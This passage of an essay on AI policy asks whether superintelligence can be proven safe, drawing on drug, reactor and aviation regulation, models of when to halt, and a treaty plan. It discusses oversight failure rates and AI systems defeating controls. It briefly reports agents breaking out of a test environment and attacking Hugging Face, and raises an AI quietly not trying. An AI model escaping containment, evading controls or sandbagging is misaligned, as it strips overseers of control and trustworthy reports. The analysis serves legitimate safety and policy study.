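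Browne is right that superintelligence has no equivalent of this calculation, but probably nobody could produce one yet. A scientist in 1800 could not have calculated whether the air would ignite, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. Researchers likewise have no theory relating an AI system's training to what it will try to do. Without one, they can't tell which assumptions are pessimistic enough.

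### How much a failed search proves

If people have looked for a way to keep superintelligence safe and have not found one, how much less likely is it that one exists?

Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that there is a solution. Let *d* be the probability that the search would have found it if there is one. A search can fail in two ways. Either a solution exists and the search missed it, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *d*), or there is no solution, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. The chance that a solution exists after all is the share of the total that comes from a missed solution:

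*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.3, there is a 0.49 probability that a solution exists but the search misses it, and a 0.3 probability that no solution exists. The chance that a solution exists after a failed search is therefore 0.49 / 0.79, or about 0.62. The table gives this chance for other values of *p* and *d*.

| Chance before the search (*p*) | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 0.9 |
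|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The failure of a weak search should barely change anyone's estimate. With *d* at 0.3, an optimist who began at 95 percent drops to 93, and a pessimist who began at 10 percent drops to 7, which leaves them about as far apart as before. A failed search should change many minds only if it was very likely to succeed.

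Lists of open problems in mathematics give a rough idea of how often a serious search succeeds, because nearly every problem on them has an answer, even if the answer is that a conjecture is false. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026, tracks several such lists. Mathematicians had resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 26 years and five of the 18 problems that Stephen Smale posed in 1998, one of those five with the help of AI. They resolved 13 of the 101 items on Ben Green's list of open problems from 2019 to 2025, a rate that would resolve about 37 in twenty years. So the success rate over roughly two decades is about 14 to 37 percent.

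The search for a way to control superintelligence has also lasted about two decades, by Ellen's reckoning. For most of that time few people worked on it, as the 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* complained, and they had no AI systems like the ones they worried about. Unlike the mathematicians, they did not agree on an exact statement of the problem. This suggests that *d* is below the mathematicians' rate, perhaps 0.05 to 0.3. It is probably rising, because AI companies have since hired many more researchers, but 0.9 would be hard to defend.

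A search can also fail because nobody recognises the answer. Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but nobody who followed the list had realised it. This could happen more easily with superintelligence, because one of the published proposals might already be good enough without anyone being able to confirm it.

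Failure reveals much more about how difficult the problem is. Hubinger's essay on alignment, which he published as evhub, uses a graph by his colleague Chris Olah that spreads probability over different levels of difficulty instead of asking only whether a solution exists. Suppose someone starts with these beliefs:

| How hard is the problem? | Chance before the search | Chance that the search would succeed | Chance after it fails |
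|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Hard | 30% | 10% | 34% |
| Very hard | 20% | 0% | 25% |
| Impossible | 30% | 0% | 38% |

On average the search would find an existing solution 30 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. After a failed search, the chance that a solution exists falls only from 70 to 62 percent, but the chance that an easy one exists falls from 20 to 2.5 percent. The failure is therefore weak evidence for Yampolskiy's claim that no method can exist, and fairly strong evidence against a developer's expectation of solving the safety problem quickly once superintelligence is close.

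Nobody has found a proof that safe superintelligence is impossible, which is also some evidence that it is possible. But this evidence is weak if, as Ellen complains, few people have looked for such a proof. She points out that one large funder had spent tens of millions of dollars on research that assumes a solution exists, and asks whether a few million should go to investigating whether there is none. If a search would have had a 10 percent chance of finding an impossibility proof were safe superintelligence impossible, its failure raises the 62 percent in the example to about 64. A well-funded search would be more informative whatever its result. A proof of impossibility would be far more valuable than another decade of inconclusive failure.

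### Open problems that fell in 2026

A long search can end quickly, as some did this year. Within a few months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes this as unprecedented in the history of science. One of the problems was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's Claude models. In the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal criticise how AI companies pursue famous problems, but accept that AI can now solve major ones in many fields.

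So 167 years of failure by excellent mathematicians were no sign that the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach, or even a good guide to when it would be proved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as noting that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. The value of *d* describes only the search that has already taken place, so earlier failures are little help in predicting what happens once a much more powerful kind of search is available.

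The same results show how easily even a powerful search can miss an answer. In October, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved or advanced 372 of them. It completely solved 63 percent of those 372, or about 6 percent of all the problems. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the model had spent the same effort on a problem and failed, the chance that an answer exists would hardly have changed.

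Research can settle a question with an answer people didn't hope for. Of the 372 results, 78 were counterexamples, which refute a general claim by giving a case where it fails. AI research on superintelligence might likewise prove that some kinds of safety are unattainable. Such a proof would be bad news for developers but very useful to governments.

### Can anyone check the answer?

Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check a proof. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Claude's explanation of the Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. No mathematician could have read it in two days, but some experts were convinced within that time because they had double-checked the Lean version. Mistakes in mathematics also tend to have minor consequences. OpenAI withdrew three of its October proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody was harmed.

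Easy checking does not guarantee fast progress. Anyone can measure how strong a chess program is or how quickly a small language model trains, but the August note found no clear acceleration in either. It did find a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, which people can also confirm quickly. The maintainers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic, disclosed 39 flaws in just over seven months of 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Being able to check an answer therefore seems to help a great deal when AI is already good at finding candidate answers, and much less when it isn't.

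Part of the safety problem can be written in a form that computers can check. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how Resolution, the organisation where Irving is now chief scientist, had AI agents translate a major theorem of geometry into the proof language Lean. The agents wrote about 600,000 lines in a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution hopes to use the theorem to study how the course of a model's training affects its behaviour in new situations. The proof is reliable, but people still have to judge whether the mathematics describes a real AI system.

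The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is trying to check safety more directly. Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the plan, which is to watch a model's structure form during training, use this to calculate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically, and then train it to make that probability smaller. Researchers would not need to see an example of a catastrophic failure first. They could test the method on common behaviour. If it predicts that a model will refuse 3 percent of requests, they can run the model 10,000 times and check for about 300 refusals. They could not practically run the model enough times to test a prediction of one catastrophe in a billion uses, so they would have to trust that a method that works for common events also works for very rare ones. The calculation also needs a description of the situations the model will face.

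People therefore disagree about whether this year's mathematics is good news for safety. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that it is, because Claude worked on an extremely hard problem for weeks with little supervision and did not misbehave. On this view, an AI system clever enough to automate safety research may also be trustworthy enough to do it. A commenter replies that this helps only if a solution exists. The commenter suspects that lasting alignment doesn't exist, and imagines a superhuman researcher reporting this and being told to try harder.

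Yudkowsky is more pessimistic, because he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building more capable AI. If he is right, and safety is harder to test than capability, automated research will widen capability's lead over safety. Even a very successful research programme could then produce a superintelligence before anyone has a way to keep it safe.

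Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed anything wrong if Claude had said that the Riemann hypothesis was too hard for it. Lean, which can expose a false proof, can't show that a system has stopped trying. In time, companies may report that thousands of AI researchers worked on alignment for years and found nothing. Such a search would appear to have a high value of *d*, but it would be strong evidence that no solution exists only if people had good reason to think that the systems had really tried and that somebody would have recognised any solution they found.

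## Who has to prove safety in other fields

As long as nobody can establish whether a superintelligence would be safe, whoever has the burden of proof loses. Max Tegmark wants the builder to have it. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate about the *Statement on Superintelligence*, he argued that every other industry with powerful technology already works this way. Under his proposal, a company would have to persuade independent experts with no money at stake, using quantitative evidence of harms and benefits, before it could go ahead. His opponent, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks Tegmark misdescribes what regulators ask for, and that AI doesn't fit that kind of regulation anyway.

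American rules for drugs, reactors and airliners bear out Tegmark on who carries the burden, but not on how precisely the law defines it.

### New drugs

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse to approve a new drug unless the company shows that it is safe for its intended use and provides "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that it works. "Safe" here means that the benefits outweigh the harms, so a cancer drug may have side effects that would rule out a headache pill.

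Companies usually test a drug on animals first, then on 20 to 80 people, then on up to several hundred, and finally on several hundred to several thousand. For drugs that people take for years to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidance adopted by the FDA suggests testing the drug on about 1,500 people in total, at least 100 of them for a year. These figures are not legally binding, and testing on 1,500 people can still miss rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one user in 1,000, there is a 22 percent chance that none of the 1,500 will have it. If it occurs in one in 10,000, the chance is 86 percent.

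Tegmark's main example is thalidomide, a sedative that some pregnant women took for morning sickness. He said that it caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. In fact the FDA withheld approval, and it counted 17 affected children in the United States, out of more than 10,000 worldwide. A company had applied to sell the drug in September 1960, when the law allowed a new drug onto the market after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, objected repeatedly because she found the safety evidence inadequate, and reports of nerve damage added to her doubts. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, a few months after doctors abroad had linked the drug to birth defects.

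The true story supports Tegmark's argument better than his own version does. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first objected. Because the company had to show that the drug was safe, she could protect people from a harm that nobody had yet thought to list. But a gap in the rule had already let the company give tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials, and some of the 17 children were born to women who took them. Later in 1962, Congress tightened the rules for trials and ended automatic approval.

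### Nuclear reactors

A company can get permission to build a nuclear reactor without calculating that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Tegmark says the law requires this calculation before construction starts, but the figure he cites, though real, is not a legal requirement.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but never defines the phrase. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of nuclear reactors until 1975. Before then, regulators made pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents and relied on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing a disaster. The NRC, which took over in the 1970s, still asks for "reasonable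 assurance" of adequate protection rather than certainty.

Tegmark's figure is a target for core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. If 100 reactors each just met it, they would have one such accident per century on average. Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective to a Fundamental Commission Safety*, a memo to the NRC's commissioners, calls the target a subsidiary benchmark and explains that the agency's safety goals neither replace its regulations nor define adequate protection. An NRC guide for applicants adds a target of one in a million per year for a large release of radioactive material, and describes both figures as "goals and not regulatory requirements".

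A company also does not always have to do the calculation before building. The NRC's *Content of Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Information in Light-Water Power Reactor* (2026) confirms that the traditional licensing route does not require a probabilistic risk assessment for a construction permit. Reactors are expected to have an "extremely low probability" of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material, but the regulation gives no figure.

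The law does contain some numerical limits. Part 53, an optional new set of rules described in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), limits the radiation dose at a plant's boundary to 25 rem for accidents the plant must be designed to withstand. That is about 40 times what an average American receives in a year. The rules set no comparable limit on how often accidents may happen. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, complains in *Part 53* that the rules never settle what is "safe enough", but finds that they do not reduce the burden of proof. These requirements may soon change again because the NRC proposed a broad overhaul in September (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

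Regulators have openly accepted some deaths. In 1980 an advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause fewer than two delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and never more than 10.

### Airliners

A binding regulation requires that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". A failure is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) interprets "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type, with a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

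The number is non-binding guidance, and meeting it is not always enough. It also allows some risk. If all the aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours, a failure whose probability is exactly at the limit has about a 10 percent chance of happening at some point.

The figure came from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per ten million flight hours from all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic system failures and divided the limit by a hundred. Nobody could derive a limit for superintelligence this way, because it has no accident record.

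Two other parts of the approach don't depend on a record. With narrow exceptions, engineers have to assume that any single component will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA also doesn't require a probability where nobody can calculate one. Evacuations vary too much for such a calculation, so the FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability tests for the emergency equipment.

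### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Biologists once stopped some of their own work because they lacked a way to make it safe. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread. The request covered experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, or that put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into them. The pause was to last until scientists had either assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the bacteria from spreading.

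About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They could not establish that the experiments were safe, so they ranked them by estimated risk and set stricter precautions for the riskier ones, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed facilities. Riskier work would also need bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most experiments could then resume, though the participants wanted the most dangerous ones to wait. The National Institutes of Health turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

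A method of containment ended the pause in less than two years. The weakened bacteria were a technical advance. One strain of *E. coli* needed nutrients that it would rarely find outside a laboratory, and the standard required that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA there. The guidelines became looser over the following years, as experiments showed less danger than many had feared.

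This is the most encouraging precedent for a conditional halt, but containment was easier to test. Researchers could check whether the weakened strain survived before adding a dangerous gene, and the gene would not make the bacteria better at escaping. A superintelligence is dangerous because of its intelligence, so a test without that intelligence leaves out the main threat to containment.

### Can a regulator ask for a negative?

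Ball's first reply to Tegmark is that regulators seldom ask anyone to prove a negative. The FAA requires a company to show that subsystems meet technical standards, such as one for the metal in a turbine, rather than prove that its plane won't crash. It also has rules for suppliers and how they manage risk. Tegmark accepts that components matter, but thinks the government cares about overall results, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and should leave the rest to the company.

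The aviation rule supports each of them in part. "No catastrophic failure, except with extremely low probability" is a negative claim, so regulators do ask applicants to show a negative, though not with certainty. But applicants do this much as Ball describes, by listing what the aircraft's systems do, working out how each could fail, and collecting evidence about the parts.

His next point, that a general AI system has no set list of functions to check, is harder to answer. An altimeter does one job, and an engineer can ask what happens if it reads too high, reads too low or stops. For general AI, Tegmark would have the regulator list harms instead of functions. A company might have to show that its system won't overthrow the government or teach terrorists to make biological weapons. The regulator's list would be short, but the company would still have to consider every way the system could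 cause those harms. Ball also expects the list to grow. He thinks a regulator with such broad powers would come under pressure to block useful systems, for example because they replace workers.

Ball thinks anyone who proposes rules in advance should also have to show that the benefits justify the drawbacks, because such rules fix assumptions that may turn out to be wrong. For example, he says the FDA relies on average results from large groups of patients, which works poorly for treatments tailored to one person. He would rather let standards develop from experience and have courts make companies pay for harm in the meantime.

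"Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Tegmark asked. Ball conceded that liability is no help in that case and works poorly for rare disasters in general. For extinction, his position therefore depends on the risk being very small. In the debate he put it at about 0.01 percent, compared with Tegmark's figure of over 90 percent for losing control if AI stays unregulated. (According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball later wrote that he had made up the number on the spot, because he doesn't take the concept seriously.)

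Even a 0.01 percent chance of extinction would be high by the standards of nuclear power. One goal Callan describes is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the limit is one in 2 million a year. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk equals the probability of extinction. A 0.01 percent chance spread over 20 years is one in 200,000 a year, ten times the limit.

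The FDA's approach would be more lenient, because large enough benefits could justify a larger risk. But nobody could opt out of the risk from a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse a drug.

### A safety case for superintelligence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The debate-based safety case sketched by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues covers an AI research agent that is not extremely superhuman. A safety case for a superintelligence would need at least the following steps.

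| Step | What could support it | Accepted evidence today |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system, its uses and what it can reach | Design documents and limits on later changes | Obtainable for a fixed system |
| 2. Set the harms to avoid and their highest tolerable probability | A public decision | **None:** no agreed limit |
| 3. Find the ways the system could cause those harms | A hazard analysis, with reasons to think it complete | **None** |
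| 4. Show that the system does not aim at them | A tested theory of how training produces aims, or a reliable way to read them | **None** |
| 5. Show that people could stop it if it did | Attacks on the controls by an equally capable opponent | **None:** only tests with weaker attackers |
| 6. Show that results from weaker systems carry over | Correct predictions over several generations of models | **None** that reaches superintelligence |
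| 7. Show that no single fault defeats both alignment and control | Evidence that they fail for different reasons | **None** |
| 8. Show that operators would notice a false assumption in time | Monitoring and shutdown that have worked under attack | Partial, for current systems |

The second step needs a political decision more than research. The Breakthrough Institute expects most reactor developers to use established benchmarks where Part 53 leaves the choice to them, but AI developers have no such benchmarks.

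The seventh step comes from aviation's rule that an aircraft would not normally pass if a single failure could be catastrophic, however small the probability. A developer might be very confident that a superintelligence has the right aims, but if nothing else protected people, one mistake about those aims would be catastrophic.

Controls that do well in tests may not add much protection. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the system has dangerous aims, and the controls fail in 1 percent of tests. If dangerous aims don't change the chance of failure, the combined risk is 0.01 percent. But if a system with dangerous aims could defeat the controls nine times out of ten, the risk is 0.9 percent, 90 times higher. Tests with well-behaved or weaker systems can't show which figure is right.

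For the fifth step, Tegmark has said that he and three students calculated that oversight fails 92 percent of the time in their most optimistic scenario. He apparently meant the work by Engels, Baek and colleagues on Guards and Houdinis, but their published estimate of failure was only about 48 percent in the game most favourable to oversight. No regulator could treat such extrapolations as a measurement of the real risk, whether they favoured the developer or not.

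### Does anyone have to build it first?

Ball's last objection is that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating about it. "You have to build at least big parts of it," he said, and study them in a constrained setting. If so, a prohibition that lasts until scientists agree on safety might never end, because it would forbid the research they need. (Letting one approved group do that research would create a monopoly, which also worries him.)

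Other fields deal with the same problem in stages. Companies can learn what a drug does to people only by giving it to people, so they begin with a few dozen. The NRC can let construction of a nuclear plant start while some safety questions still need research, if the applicant has a programme to answer them and there is reasonable assurance that it will do so before the plant is complete. The company then needs a separate licence to operate the plant. Under a rule from October, applicants can also rely on demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has authorised. The NRC accepts a combination of analysis, test programmes, prototypes and operating experience as evidence that a design's safety features work.

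The objection is therefore a sound argument against requiring full proof of safety before anything is built, which no other field requires, but not against requiring evidence from each stage to justify the next. Ball's own suggestion needs the second requirement, because someone would have to show that the constrained setting does constrain the system. Nobody can assume that it does, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July.

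For superintelligence, the stages would have to begin earlier than they do for drugs. The NRC can safely allow a reactor to be built before deciding whether it can operate, because a reactor without fuel can't melt down. AI development has no known point equivalent to loading the fuel. A system might become dangerous during training, before anyone has measured what it can do. Tegmark sometimes overlooks this. He said he would be happy to start by requiring companies to make their case before they "launch" a system, whereas the Statement would prohibit development. A rule about launching would leave the same gap as the drug law of 1960, which kept thalidomide off the market but did not prevent its use in trials.

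A regulator could instead require permission for each large training run. To get it, the developer would have to predict what the new system will be able to do and how it will behave, and show that the planned controls have a wide safety margin. If the predictions were wrong, the developer would have to explain why before training anything stronger. Smaller steps between systems would make the predictions easier, but the risks add up over many steps, as they do when each AI system helps align the next.

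Such a scheme also depends on people surviving a failure at every stage. If MIRI is right that nobody can rehearse a system's first real chance to take over, Ball's objection still has some force here. But it counts at least as much against building the system as against prohibiting it. If people could learn whether the system was safe only by building it, the test would expose them to the danger they wanted to rule out. They could avoid this only with a theory that covered the untested step, like the one behind the calculation about igniting the atmosphere.

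## What a halt would gain and cost

Governments may have to decide whether to allow superintelligence before anyone can show whether it would be safe. A halt could prevent a catastrophe, but it would also deprive people of whatever good superintelligence would have done. The lack of a verifiable way to keep it safe doesn't settle the decision, which also depends on how large the risk is, how quickly research can reduce it and how much people lose by waiting.

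### The precautionary principle

Governments agreed to a version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A similar rule for AI would allow a halt but not require one, since somebody would still have to argue that the halt would do more good than harm. A stronger version of the principle forbids anything new until its proponents show that it is safe. Dean Ball meant something like this stronger version when he called Tegmark's proposal "precautionary principle-based" in Shapira's debate.

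The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that the stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids every choice, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its safety is certain protects some patients from side effects but lets others, who are harder to identify, die of the disease. If governments halted superintelligence, the comparable victims would be people who die of illnesses it could have cured.

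Defenders of a halt reply that extinction cannot be undone, whereas people can end a delay whenever they like. Sunstein partly agrees, since he supports extra caution about harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. But death during a delay is irreversible too. Unlike extinction, a delay leaves humanity alive and allows future generations to be born. How much this difference matters depends on how much weight future people deserve.

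### A small model of waiting

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a successful superintelligence is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if somebody builds it now, *g* the share of that risk that a year of research would remove, and *c* the share of the value that people lose by waiting a year.

Building now is worth 1 − *r* on average. After a year's wait, the risk is *r* − *rg*, so building then is worth (1 − *c*)(1 − *r* + *rg*). Waiting is better if

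*rg* > *c*(1 − *r* + *rg*).

The left side is the extra chance of success, and the right side is the loss from the delay. In this example, *g* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.01. If the risk is 50 percent, a year of research adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success and the loss from the delay is equivalent to about 0.5 points, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk is 2 percent, the research adds only 0.1 points and the loss is about 1 point, so waiting isn't worthwhile.

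The gain and loss from waiting are equal when the risk is about 17 percent. Someone who puts the present risk at 50 percent should therefore wait 22 years, until research has brought it below 17 percent. Two people who agree about the value of superintelligence and the pace of research can still disagree about a halt if one puts the present risk at 50 percent and the other at 2 percent.

They can also agree about the risk and disagree about the cost of delay. The next table keeps *g* at 0.05.

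| Value lost per year of delay (*c*) | Risk below which waiting no longer pays | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 108 years |
| 1% | 17% | 22 years |
| 2.5% | 34% | 8 years |

Slightly less than 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so the middle row roughly suits someone who cares only about people alive today and expects superintelligence to save them from ageing. The top row suits someone who cares equally about everyone who might live over the next 10,000 years, because one year is only a ten-thousandth of what is at stake for them.

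Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on how fast research reduces the risk. If a year of work removes only 1 percent of the risk (*g*) and *c* is also 1 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 50 percent. If *g* is zero, waiting for a solution is never worthwhile, because none will come and a halt "until it is solved" would be permanent.

The model is misleading in that case, because it gives never building superintelligence the same value as extinction. Many people have lived well without superintelligence. Let *v* be the value of a world that never builds it, on the same scale. If research can't reduce the risk, people should build superintelligence only if 1 − *r* is greater than *v*. Someone who thinks *v* is 0.6 should reject any risk above 40 percent. So if Yampolskiy is right that no method can exist, the pace of research no longer matters, and the choice depends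 on the risk and on how good life could be without superintelligence.

Nobody knows the values of *r* or *g*. The model also assumes that people would notice when the risk had fallen far enough, which is doubtful if they can't verify whether a system is safe.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he now compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He points out that 170,000 people die every day. His calculations consider only the interests of people already alive.

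In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *r*, building it raises average life expectancy if (1 − *r*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

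That model allows only two choices, to build now or never. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually less than ten years. If research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives no wait for a starting risk of 2 percent, about 9 years for 50 percent, and about 20 years for 90 percent. In the last two cases, the wait ends when the risk has fallen to about 32 percent. Below that level, in this model, the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the benefit of another year of research.

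One of his simplifications overstates the harm of waiting. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, he assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population per year. With that rate, the same formula gives a wait of about 28 years instead of 9. That is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best wait is probably between 9 and 28 years.

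Bostrom also finds that the best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future or prefer a safe 40 years to a gamble on 1,400, and shorter if life after success is much better as well as longer. He acknowledges that people's interests conflict, since someone who is old or seriously ill has little to lose from an early attempt, while a healthy child has a great deal.

Bostrom's analysis leaves out two considerations, and both omissions favour building soon. He sets future generations aside for later work, though he notes that his 2003 paper found even very long delays can be worthwhile if everyone who might ever live counts and the delay reduces the risk of extinction. He also leaves out medical progress that doesn't need superintelligence. He writes that if people became confident that ordinary research would soon cut age-related decline by 90 percent, waiting 50 years might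 be no worse than waiting less than 10 is now, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is.

### Early or late?

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have a system that could become superintelligent but before they put it into wide use. Researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects a "safety windfall", in which safety research advances very rapidly for some weeks or months and quickly for perhaps another year, before the easier problems run out. He therefore suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for a few months or years. During the pause, developers would test the system to decide when to proceed, but the tests only help if developers are willing to wait when the results are bad.

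Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to stop much earlier, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. They also argue that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who could train another, which is far more intrusive than controlling training alone.

They disagree mainly about whether people can safely study a superintelligence before releasing it. In Bostrom's models, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so the only drawback of keeping the system in a laboratory is delay. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had released them in that form. If a superintelligence could escape in the same way, the late pause would begin after the most dangerous step. If people could contain it, stopping early would give up the most productive period of safety research.

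### How a prohibition could work

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training any AI system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations). Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and developers could continue to build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

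Inspectors could check compliance mainly by monitoring the chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and Miotti points out that very few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The data centres that house the chips use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images.

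Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need constant physical access, though Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking.

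Counting chips would not be enough to enforce a halt for long, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and its developer would not need permission. Eventually an ordinary computer might be enough to train it.

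The treaty would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea." They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would penalise forbidden research, and international inspectors could interview people who had worked in the field under Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*'s draft treaty. The restriction on research is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher also acknowledges in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

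If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the others could use export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, they would have the right to carry out limited cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. This threat might deter a small country, but against a nuclear power it would be either hard to believe or extremely dangerous to carry out.

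The restrictions would remain until the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring several years of success in solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, and controls against misuse. They expect that this could take decades. They also list the plan's drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and investors, the end of America's technological lead, and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

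### Defining superintelligence in law

Ball's first objection to a ban is that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want. He imagines a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up many sciences, and reasons about law and writes code better than anyone. He expects such a system by about 2030 and doesn't think it would necessarily be dangerous, but many definitions would include it.

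*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, counts a system as superintelligent if it can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A court might well decide that some existing models qualify. The alternative test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to what worries people but much harder to apply.

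Tegmark answers that a law doesn't need to define superintelligence, because it can list the harms that developers must rule out. He adds that the *Statement on Superintelligence* is vague on purpose, and that people agreed child labour should be illegal before anyone had worked out exactly what counted as a child or labour. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi reports Ball's reply that child labour is much easier to regulate.

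Zvi, who signed the Statement, reads it as a ban only on actions with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence. He notes that many of the Statement's critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, such a ban would hardly affect the industry for now. But someone would have to recognise the dangerous step before a company took it. The limit on computation avoids this problem because anyone can measure computation in advance, but it also forbids many harmless systems. With present knowledge, a ban narrow enough to allow those systems can't also have a large safety margin.

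### Monopoly and tyranny

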